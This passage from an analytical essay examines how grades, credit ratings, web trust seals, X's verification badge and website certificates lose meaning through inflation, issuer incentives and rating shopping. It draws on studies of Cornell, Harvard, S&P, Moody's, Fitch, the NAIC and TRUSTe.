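Rather than limit grades, Cornell's faculty senate voted in 1996 to publish each course's median grade online and print it on transcripts. This would let readers see that a B-minus in a course with a median of C-plus might be a stronger result than a B-plus in a course with a median of A. The online list appeared in fall 1997, but *The Cornell Daily Sun*'s "Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation" (2007) reported that medians would appear on transcripts only for students entering in 2008. For a decade, students could look up which courses were graded leniently, while employers reading their transcripts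 saw only the letter grades.

Bar and Zussman examined more than 800,000 course grades from 1990 to 2004. Before the medians went online, a course's past median had no detectable effect on its enrolment. Afterwards, courses with a median one full grade higher had 18% more students. The strongest students were less drawn to these courses, where the share of students with high admission scores was about 12% lower. Visits to the website peaked when students were choosing courses.

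The effect on rankings was larger. For economics graduates, Bar and Zussman compared each student's rank by average grade with the rank after adjusting for how generously each course was graded. The gap between the two ranks was more than three times as large for students who had the list throughout their studies as for those who graduated before it existed.

Its effect on average grades was probably modest. Bar and Zussman estimated it at 0.02 points in a rough simulation, and the link with enrolment disappeared when they included small courses and those offered every semester. They had no comparison group, and a high median may reflect good teaching. The published version, *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009), nevertheless attributes "a significant share" of the later acceleration in grades to students' choices.

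Issuers react to published figures too. *Information and Inflation*, a study of Occidental College, found that after teachers began receiving average grades from across the campus, stricter courses raised their grades by 0.08 points more than lenient ones did.

Publishing an issuer's pass rate therefore lets relying parties discount a lenient issuer's labels, but it also helps applicants with rating shopping. At Cornell, students, who correspond to the applicants, could see median grades before transcript readers could. Cornell later printed the medians on transcripts, which is like printing the pass rate on the label. That would have been a fairer test of the idea, but Bar and Zussman's data end before the change. The university stopped printing medians 15 years after it began, according to NeuroDojo (2024).

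### Harvard's cap and what a quota does

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit As in each course to 20% of students plus four, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reported. The cap doesn't apply to A-minuses. It starts in fall 2027, with a review after three years. Stuart Shieber, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, expected the cap to bring As down to about 35% of grades, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*.

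The only result so far predates the vote. Fox News reported that the share of As fell to 53.4% in fall 2025, after Claybaugh's report urged teachers to grade more strictly. That drop is measured from a full year to a single semester. Alisha Holland, Shieber's co-chair, warned that such appeals often have "small, temporary, and uneven" effects.

A cap limits how many labels can be given but doesn't determine what each one means. Suppose two courses have 80 students each, and 40 do exceptional work in one but only five in the other. If both teachers give As to the top 60%, all 45 students who did exceptional work get one, but so do 51 of the other 115, and the likelihood ratio is 2.3. Under Harvard's cap, each teacher can give 20 As. If both give all 20, the As go to 25 students who did exceptional work and 15 who didn't. The likelihood ratio rises to 4.3, but 20 students who did exceptional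 work don't get an A. The second teacher could give only five As, but the cap creates no incentive to do so.

The Harvard Crimson's editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) argues that a common standard is different from a common distribution. It points to highly selective courses such as Mathematics 55, where nearly everyone is exceptional. The share of As in Rinard's philosophy department rose from 30% to 66% in ten years. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026), Rinard plans exams that leave an A-minus open to everyone who does excellent work. This is kinder to students, but it makes the A-minus the highest grade without a limit, so the pressures that inflated As can inflate it too.

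Under this formula, 80 students in one course can receive 20 As, but the same students split into four courses of 20 can receive 32. An issuer under a similar rule could gain labels by splitting itself up. A percentage limit also lets an issuer give more labels when weak applicants join: if 80 students with no chance of an A joined a course of 80, the limit would rise from 20 to 36. A fixed number of labels would be safer for an issuer that faces mass-produced applications.

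Some issuers may leave the letter-grade system. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026) reports that some performance classes are considering dropping letter grades and others are moving to more concrete measures.

Harvard's faculty also voted to award internal honours by students' average percentile rank within their courses. This removes the incentive to choose lenient teachers but creates an incentive to choose courses with weaker students.

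Harvard's cap applies to every teacher, so none has to grade strictly while colleagues don't, as Wellesley's capped departments did. But Harvard may still grade more strictly than other universities. Butcher and colleagues call a college's decision to act alone "unilateral disarmament", and mention job application websites that reject anyone with an average below 3.5. Princeton's evidence suggests that fears of harm to students are exaggerated, at least for graduates of a famous university, but those fears still create pressure to repeal a limit. A public cap could provide the commitment to honest grading that schools lack in Chan and colleagues' model, if employers know about it and expect it to last.

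Butcher and colleagues suggest that colleges act together. The Daily Princetonian (2026) reported that Dartmouth, Columbia and MIT had formally taken up the issue of grade inflation by September 2026. Princeton's dean told Cipriano that the university had no plans to change its policy.

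## Credit ratings and who pays for them

Agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue credit ratings, which are easier to test than grades because borrowers eventually repay or default. Finance usually calls the company that sells a bond the "issuer", but "borrower" is clearer here because that company is the one being rated.

### What a rating claims

The agencies grade bonds from AAA, which S&P defines as an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, down to D for default. Most grades divide into steps called notches, such as A+, A and A−. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative" or "junk".

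Credit ratings are meant to rank bonds, so that AAA bonds default less often than BBB bonds, and to keep the same meaning over time, so that AAA means the same this year as it did ten years ago. Rating inflation can change what AAA means without changing the ranking. For this reason, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, count a general rise in ratings as a loss of quality. An expert investor might correct for the inflation, but a regulation that refers to "investment grade" cannot. Becker and Milbourn also point out that many corporate bonds are first rated ten or even twenty years before repayment is due, so it takes a long time to find out which ratings were wrong.

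Until the 1970s, rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Cheap photocopying was spreading at the time, and investors could easily pass ratings to others who had not paid. By 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

### When S&P changed who paid

Moody's began charging borrowers four years before S&P did, which let researchers isolate the effect of the change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. If the bonds had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen as well.

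S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. If the same rise still lowered rates by that much, the borrower with the $500 million bond would save $500,000 a year, more than twice S&P's upfront fee. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a better rating.

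Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, suggests that some of the higher ratings may have been deserved rather than inflated, because a borrower under contract with a rater can give it private information. Bonsall found that more optimistic ratings from borrower-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. The change of payer raised ratings, but the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found among high-fee bonds doesn't show that it lowered rating standards, because the borrowers that paid most may also have disclosed most.

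### A third competitor

Fitch was a minor agency until it began to expand in the 1990s. In the median industry, it issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where they faced more competition. Their data ran from 1995 to 2006 and included about 19,600 yearly company ratings.

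Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, company ratings were higher by the equivalent of one notch for one company in five. The estimate fell to one company in nine in an analysis that followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in 17.

The effect on predicting default was much larger. In one version of the analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. If half of all companies were investment grade and 1% of companies defaulted, investment-grade companies would account for 11% of defaults under weak competition and 31% under strong. The investment-grade label's likelihood ratio for not defaulting would fall from about 4.4 to 1.6.

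Borrowers shopping for better ratings cannot easily explain this. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the borrower refuses to pay, so a borrower can't hide a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future income that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

Companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which counts against the alternative explanation that defaults there were harder to predict. That explanation also would not account for higher ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) pose a more serious challenge in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings.

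Results for government debt are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller rival, gained share. The effect seems to depend on who the competitor is, and the case that competition inflates corporate ratings is weaker than it looks from Becker and Milbourn's figures alone.

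### AAA ratings on pooled mortgages

Corporate ratings held up fairly well in the 2008 financial crisis. The worst rating failures were in structured finance, where a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top tranche can be safer than the loans behind it. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of this kind, and many CDOs held tranches of mortgage pools.

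The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's rated AAA between 2000 and 2007. Of those rated AAA in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,880 downgrades of structured securities by Moody's in the first nine months of 2008, against 986 in the whole of 2006. Almost a third of the 2008 downgrades were of securities rated AAA. The average downgrade was 5.6 notches, enough to take an AAA security to about A−. The average corporate downgrade was 1.8 notches in 2002, a very bad year for corporate bonds.

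Even so, the ratings were still somewhat informative. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), which defends charging borrowers for ratings, notes that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This ranking was little help to a bank or pension fund whose rules treated AAA as a fixed level of safety.

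### Faulty models or faulty incentives

The agencies' main defence is that they made an honest mistake. Deven Sharma, then S&P's president, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. He also said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please borrowers.

A small modelling error can do great damage in structured finance. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 30 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in a hundred million. But suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default in nine years out of ten and a 55% chance in the tenth, when house prices fall. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in ten.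 A rater who judged every loan correctly but assumed independent defaults would therefore greatly underestimate the tranche's risk.

Raters made errors of this kind. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Competitors' errors also overlapped, since S&P and Moody's gave the same initial rating to about 70% of the tranches that both rated.

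Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, because their ratings on the mortgage securities they were monitoring stayed too high from 2007 to 2009. S&P had no commercial reason to keep those ratings high in that period, and public attention gave it a strong reason to correct them. This is fair evidence of incompetence, though an agency may also be slow to downgrade because downgrading means admitting an earlier mistake.

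The strongest evidence against a purely honest mistake is that one leading agency gave AAA ratings to a larger share of CDOs than its own model supported. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the two shares for 916 CDOs. In an earlier draft (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the actual AAA share was larger by 12.1 percentage points on average, and 84% of adjustments were upward. The agency added almost nothing for the fifth of CDOs that did best in the model, but for the fifth that did worst, it raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

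CDOs with larger upward adjustments suffered worse downgrades. If analysts had based the adjustments on information missing from the model, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the others. Neither the manager's experience nor features such as insurance explained the adjustments.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments of a single agency. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them after sale, which had different financial incentives. Ignorance shared by the whole agency cannot explain this difference. CDOs rated on more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. But about four-fifths of the CDOs would have kept all their AAA ratings under the monitoring department's procedures, so most of the failure must have had causes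 that this comparison doesn't capture.

Incentives also turn honest errors into inflated labels. According to the 2009 draft, the banks designing CDOs could use the agencies' software free of charge, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. When applicants can't see an issuer's mistakes, some labels come out too good and others too bad, but applicants who can run the test themselves will build whatever it overrates.

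#### How much was shopping?

Borrowers selling structured debt could shop for ratings more easily than ordinary companies, because they could withhold the information an unwanted agency would need. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in 30,499 tranches held by CDOs, most of them backed by mortgages. They reasoned that a tranche with only one rating was more likely to have been shopped around.

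By January 2008, 12.8% of tranches with one rater had been downgraded, compared with 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. But after Benmelech and Dlugosz controlled for the type of security and when it was issued, a single rating raised the chance of a downgrade by 6.1 percentage points. Among tranches originally rated AAA, a single rating raised it by 13.8 points compared with two.

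Even so, only 238 of the 4,938 downgraded tranches, or about 5%, had a single rater, so shopping for one lenient agency cannot have caused much of the collapse. Benmelech and Dlugosz raise the possibility that a borrower with two agencies can make both lenient by threatening to drop one.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what ratings shopping alone would predict. Agencies also raised ratings above their models' results when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a second rating was a good sign, perhaps because one examined mainly mortgage securities early in the crisis and the other CDO defaults. If the agencies were matching each other, a relying party that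 insisted on two ratings would have gained little protection.

### When rules require a high rating

Investors paid attention to ratings before any rule required them to. John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, for railroad bonds, using mostly public information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that yields rose on bonds whose ratings were lower than their market prices implied, which means the ratings changed what investors would pay.

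Rules now restrict many funds to highly rated bonds and require insurers to hold more capital against lower-rated ones. Bernstein and colleagues argue that modern ratings could therefore have large effects even if they contained no information. This makes it hard to use market prices as evidence that ratings are informative.

Pooling let investors formally comply with such rules. A fund that could not buy a B-rated corporate loan could buy an AAA tranche backed by a pool of B-rated loans, and Benmelech and Dlugosz note that the tranche paid more interest than an ordinary bond with the same rating. But they doubt that regulation is the full explanation. Money market funds could also hold AA securities, yet structured deals typically turned 70% to 85% of their value into AAA. Many investors may have thought AAA was the only rating that meant "safe".

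Opp and colleagues' model predicts that raters will help investors get around such rules if the advantage is large enough. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would let an insurer earn more interest without holding more capital. Charging investors instead of borrowers removes one conflict of interest, but investors can also want high ratings if a rule rewards them for it.

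### Reforms after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue rating agencies and told federal agencies to remove ratings from their own rules. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after the Act, rating agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings, issued more false warnings and made less informative downgrades. The threat of lawsuits seems to have made raters cautious rather than accurate, which makes sense if overly high ratings are more likely to lead to lawsuits than overly low ones. The study of government debt found, more encouragingly, that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win market share.

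The Senate also voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to structured deals, so that borrowers could no longer choose who rated them. The final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC published its report in 2012 without adopting the proposal. The best evidence on random assignment comes from research on pollution auditors, not rating agencies.

Investor-paid agencies remain small, but researchers can compare their ratings with borrower-paid ones. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James found that some companies turn from public bonds to lenders that can judge them directly when borrower-paid ratings are higher than investor-paid ones. Bond buyers apparently give less weight to a rating they suspect is generous, so even a borrower that deserves its rating may not get the full benefit. James had been a paid expert for S&P in litigation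 over structured products.

### Private ratings held by insurers

Dodd-Frank's instruction to stop relying on ratings did not bind the state officials who regulate American insurers. They work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has an office for judging securities. An insurer can generally skip that office if a recognized agency has rated the bond, and the rating then determines how much capital the insurer must hold. That rating can be a "private letter rating," which goes only to the borrower and certain investors.

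Private ratings covered $46 billion (1.5%) of life insurers' bonds in 2018 and $481 billion (12.2%) in 2025. S&P Global (2026) reported that 94.7% of the privately rated investments that life insurers bought in one quarter counted as investment grade. Institutional Investor, citing the International Monetary Fund, reports that smaller, specialized agencies rated about 2,000 private securities in 2019 and 7,000 in 2023, while the three largest agencies stayed at about 1,000.

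#### The regulators' comparison

The NAIC compared private ratings with its own office's assessments of the same securities. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that 109 securities moved from the office's assessment to a private rating in 2023, and that about 97% of them got a better grade. The average improvement was 2.74 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reported that the average was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, and that 17 securities rose from junk to investment grade.

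These figures probably overstate how generous private ratings are on average. An insurer has little reason to replace the office's assessment with a worse private rating, so the comparison mostly includes securities whose private rating was better. The figures are good evidence that insurers shop for ratings, but not that a typical private rating is almost three notches too high. They also don't show whether the office's assessments or the private ratings were right, because nobody compared either set with later defaults.

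The NAIC withdrew its report in August 2024, saying it was considering how people might misconstrue or misuse the information. Fitch later relied on the report to criticize private ratings. KBRA, which issues such ratings, accused Fitch of disregarding accuracy to win business. Fitch answered that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions.

#### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School checked ratings against losses rather than a second opinion. They found that insurers were twice as likely to record an impairment, a lasting loss of value, on a privately rated bond as on a publicly rated one with the same grade. Yet agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. Insurers more affected by a 2021 change in capital rules also increased their share of private ratings more, which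 is consistent with wanting the label for its effect on capital.

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), writing for KBRA, object that an impairment is an accounting decision rather than a default, and that the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. The study's data also don't identify which agency rated each bond. These are real limits, but the first two also apply to publicly rated bonds, so they would explain the twofold difference only if insurers wrote down private bonds more readily or for smaller losses.

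Their objection to the study's capital estimate is stronger. Li and colleagues lowered every private rating by two notches and calculated that life insurers would need about $4 billion more capital. But the clearest evidence of inflation came from speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about a tenth of the privately rated total. Even if the estimate is right, Cox and colleagues calculate that the extra capital amounts to 0.5% of the industry's capital. Private ratings may be inflated without yet threatening insurers in general. However, mortgage securities also looked safe until 2007, and NYU Stern notes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that private credit remains untested in a prolonged downturn.

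#### The NAIC's new power

Insurers must now file the written reasoning behind a private rating, or the rating stops counting towards their capital requirement (NAIC, 2025). The NAIC also gave its office the power to challenge individual ratings. KBRA's *Private Credit* says that members approved this power in August 2024 and that its start, planned for January 2026, was delayed, but minutes from NAIC (2026) describe it as operational. In September 2026, the NAIC announced further checks on ratings and valuations, as Rodriguez (2026) reported in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*.

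The office now does a form of back-check and revokes ratings that fail. But according to an NAIC issue brief, the office can ask to set a rating aside only if its own assessment differs by at least three notches. The average gap in the withdrawn comparison was 2.74 notches. An agency that inflated every rating by two notches would never reach the threshold if the office judged each bond correctly.

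## Web trust seals, verified badges and website certificates

Researchers can measure a web seal's likelihood ratio on a large scale because a program can test a website in minutes, whereas it can take ten years to find out whether a bond's rating was right.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals for up to $7,999 a year, and websites displayed them on pages where visitors registered or paid. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

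Edelman checked about half a million of the most visited websites in a large American internet provider's records against TRUSTe's member list. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs gave each web form a different email address and counted the messages that address received. The programs also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

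By this measure, 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The table also covers BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American network that handles complaints about companies.

| Seal | Trustworthy sites with seal | Untrustworthy sites with seal | Likelihood ratio | Untrustworthy share of holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
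| TRUSTe | 874 of 516,183 | 50 of 13,198 | 0.45 | 5.4% |
| BBBOnline | 284 of 516,182 | 3 of 13,199 | 2.4 | 1.0% |

A TRUSTe seal was evidence against a site's trustworthiness. The odds that a site was trustworthy were 39 to 1 overall but about 17 to 1 for sites with the seal. Most sealed sites were still safe, but only because most sites of any kind were safe.

Careless checking alone can't push the ratio below 1. If trustworthy and untrustworthy sites had been equally likely to apply and TRUSTe had approved them all, the ratio would have been exactly 1. Unless TRUSTe preferred untrustworthy applicants, untrustworthy sites must have been at least 2.2 times as likely to apply as trustworthy ones. Such clear evidence of adverse selection is rare in real data.

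A more innocent explanation is that sites with no forms or downloads can't send spam or install spyware, and also have little use for a privacy seal. To test this, Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. Those with the seal were still less trustworthy, but the gap was smaller. His estimates imply that roughly 7% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 5% of those without it, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.7.

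The seal also seems to have got worse with time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of 1,467 were in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These shares are below 5.4% presumably because they include members too obscure for the internet provider's list. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a reputation, which worse members who joined later could exploit until users noticed. But he had no record of sites' past behaviour, so he judged the old members by their behaviour at the time of his study. If bad sites tend to close sooner, some had closed before SiteAdvisor could test them, which makes the early lists look more trustworthy than they were.

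#### A stricter seal that stayed small

BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local BBB and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnline, the stricter seal, has the better ratio, but that ratio is based on only three untrustworthy sites. A random draw of 287 sites without the seal would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time, so the advantage could be luck. Edelman writes that the result also holds among complex sites, but the estimate in his table is negative there and not statistically significant, so either the minus sign is a misprint or the advantage disappears among those sites.

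Strictness kept BBBOnline's privacy seal programme small. It had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 seals when BBBOnline closed it to newcomers. The BBB's less demanding "Reliability" seal had some 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal.

#### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded to Edelman's first posted results by saying that it rejected 12% of applicants and required all the others to make changes before they received a seal. It said SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

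TRUSTe's rules required a site to disclose how it used personal data, but didn't limit how much email it sent or what its software did. A site could therefore meet TRUSTe's standard and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman's ratio measures how informative the seal was about the harms users cared about, so it could be low even if TRUSTe applied its own narrow rules correctly. But TRUSTe sold the seal as a way to win visitors' trust in general.

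TRUSTe also disputed the four sites that Edelman had singled out. It said that two had left the programme and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never been a member and was on the list because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held the seal for more than 13 months, and that the faulty list had included at least some sister sites of FunWebProducts for at least 17 months. Such errors could have affected his counts, but more than half of the 50 untrustworthy members would have to be mistakes before the ratio reached 1.

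Enforcement after approval was weak. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two seals in ten years, and it found that none of the 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. TRUSTe pointed to one company it had publicly expelled, Gratis Internet. But TRUSTe had investigated complaints about Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

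#### Reviews that never happened

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every member each year. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process, and the order became final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

The journalist Brandon Bailey reported that TRUSTe admitted no wrongdoing and that its chief executive called the problems isolated. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said it had missed less than 10% of the checks due. But a member whose check TRUSTe skipped displayed the same seal as one that had passed. An annual check protects users only if the seal is removed when the check is missed, and an image on a web page stays there until someone removes it.

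The penalty came to less than $200 for each missed review, which advocacy groups called far too low to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid TRUSTe for those reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. That reply rather supports the critics, because a fine that takes only part of the gain deters nobody, so any real deterrent had to come from the damage to TRUSTe's reputation.

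### Whether users learn to doubt a seal

Bad publicity deters an issuer only if users hear of it and react. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) used an online experiment with 757 Americans to test how users react to such publicity. Participants looked at a fictional cloud storage service's website, which carried an invented seal, "Trusted Cloud". A control group answered questions straight away. The other participants first read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not.

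Only readers who got good news about both the seal and its issuer responded differently from the rest. Bad news about either one was enough to raise doubts, and readers found the seal about as unreliable when an article criticized only the issuer as when it criticized both. People who mistrusted the issuer also tended to mistrust the storage service and to suspect it of using the seal to manipulate them. An honest company can therefore lose trust because of its issuer's failings, which gives it a reason to leave a discredited programme and makes adverse selection worse.

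The effects were modest. Which article people read accounted for 5% to 9% of the variation in their answers. Lins and colleagues describe a "boomerang effect", in which a doubtful seal harms the company that displays it. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every participant saw a page with the seal and there was no page without one for comparison. The links between attitudes also come from answers people gave in a single sitting, about a service they could not use.

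Participants were also shown an article, unlike most shoppers. Lins and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of consumers wrongly believed that a seal's issuer had approved the company's business practices. Such misunderstandings help explain how a seal with a ratio of 0.45 could keep selling.

### X's blue badge

Twitter's blue checkmark originally showed that an account belonged to the person or organization it named. Before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, the checkmark marked journalists, politicians and other public figures. Since April 2023 it has gone to paying subscribers "regardless of perceived notability", as the business site Verdict reported. The company, now called X, no longer accepts applications under its old criteria, which required accounts to be "active, notable, and authentic".

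Besides payment, X requires a display name and photo, a confirmed phone number, recent activity and no signs of deception or spam. It says its staff review each account before the checkmark appears. None of this establishes who owns the account. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organization BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) object that X changed what the badge meant without changing how it looked. This is a clear case of label inflation, since the same mark now stands for a much weaker check.

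A fee for a badge deters honest users more than fraudsters if fraudsters gain more from the badge. Someone who impersonates a bank can recover a subscription fee from one victim, while most honest users get little from a badge. X dropped its identity check when it started charging, which is a bigger problem than the fee itself. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, notes that other platforms seem to still check the identity of users who pay for a badge.

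On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, in its first decision that a platform had broken the law. The Commission found that X's verified badge deceives users and exposes them to scams, including impersonation (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The other two breaches concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The badge accounted for €45 million of the fine, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*.

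Verfassungsblog criticized the Commission for not publishing its reasoning and for seeming to ignore the checks that X still makes. The objection has some merit, because requiring a phone number and barring recent name changes must stop some impersonators. But users had learned to read the badge's design as proof of identity, and X kept that design.

In March 2026 X offered to change the badge, and the Commission said it would assess the proposal, The News reported. Neither side gave details. Press reports suggested that people in the EU would no longer be able to simply buy the badge, and Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* called on the Commission to publish the proposal. In July the Commission accepted a plan from X. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) says the plan covers the advertising archive and researchers' access, but does not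 mention the badge.

X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court has not yet decided whether X may sell the badge in its present form, almost three years after the Commission opened proceedings.

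### What a website certificate proves

Website certificates also come from issuers that may charge the sites they approve, but software checks the certificates for the user. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real bank.example and not someone intercepting the connection. This check has five steps.

1. The site's owner creates two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may see.
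2. The owner sends the public key to a certificate authority, the company or non-profit that issues certificates.
3. The authority sets a test that only someone in control of the domain name can pass, such as placing a particular file on the site.
4. If the owner passes, the authority signs a certificate that ties the domain name to the public key until a fixed date.
5. A visitor's browser checks the name, the date and the signature, and makes the site prove that it holds the private key. The browser accepts the signature only if it leads back to an authority on the browser's own list.

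A website certificate is a provenance label. It shows that the browser has reached whoever controls the domain name, and it lets the two encrypt what they send each other. A fraudster who registers bank-example-login.com controls that name, so the certificate authority has made no mistake in certifying it. The browser's list of accepted authorities is a trust label, like the list of trusted signers for cameras and media.

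#### Why the padlock stopped helping

Browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of any site with a valid certificate. Certificates once cost money and took effort to obtain, and many sites did without them, so the padlock was weak evidence of a site's honesty even though no authority had checked for honesty. In 2015 the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates free and automatically, and browser makers increasingly pushed sites to encrypt their connections.

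Suppose that half of honest sites and a tenth of fraudulent ones once had a padlock, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If the shares rise to 98% and 95%, the ratio falls to 1.03, and visitors who read the padlock as a sign of honesty learn almost nothing from it. This differs from label inflation because no authority has lowered its standard, and the certificates are as accurate about domain names as before.

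A missing padlock is still some evidence of fraud in this example, because 5% of fraudulent sites lack one, compared with 2% of honest sites. Google's Chrome browser has moved toward flagging missing encryption instead of highlighting its presence. It has marked unencrypted sites "Not secure" since 2018, and in 2023 it replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. Google explained that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also had the padlock. In its 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant.

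#### The end of the green company name

Extended validation was an attempt to sell a stronger label. For a higher price, the certificate authority also checked that a legally registered company ran the site, and browsers displayed the company's name, often in green, next to the address.

Company names are a poor guide to identity. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate for it, for about $177 in total. Some browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the payments company Stripe, which is registered in Delaware. The certificate authority had followed its rules, since American states register company names separately and companies in different states can share a name.

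Users also paid little attention to the company name. Google researchers removed it for some Chrome users in a large field experiment and found that most measures of behaviour did not change. Chrome and Firefox moved the name into a secondary menu in autumn 2019. Fraudsters may rarely have obtained these certificates, in which case the likelihood ratio stayed high throughout, but the name could not protect users who ignored it.

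### How browser makers remove an issuer

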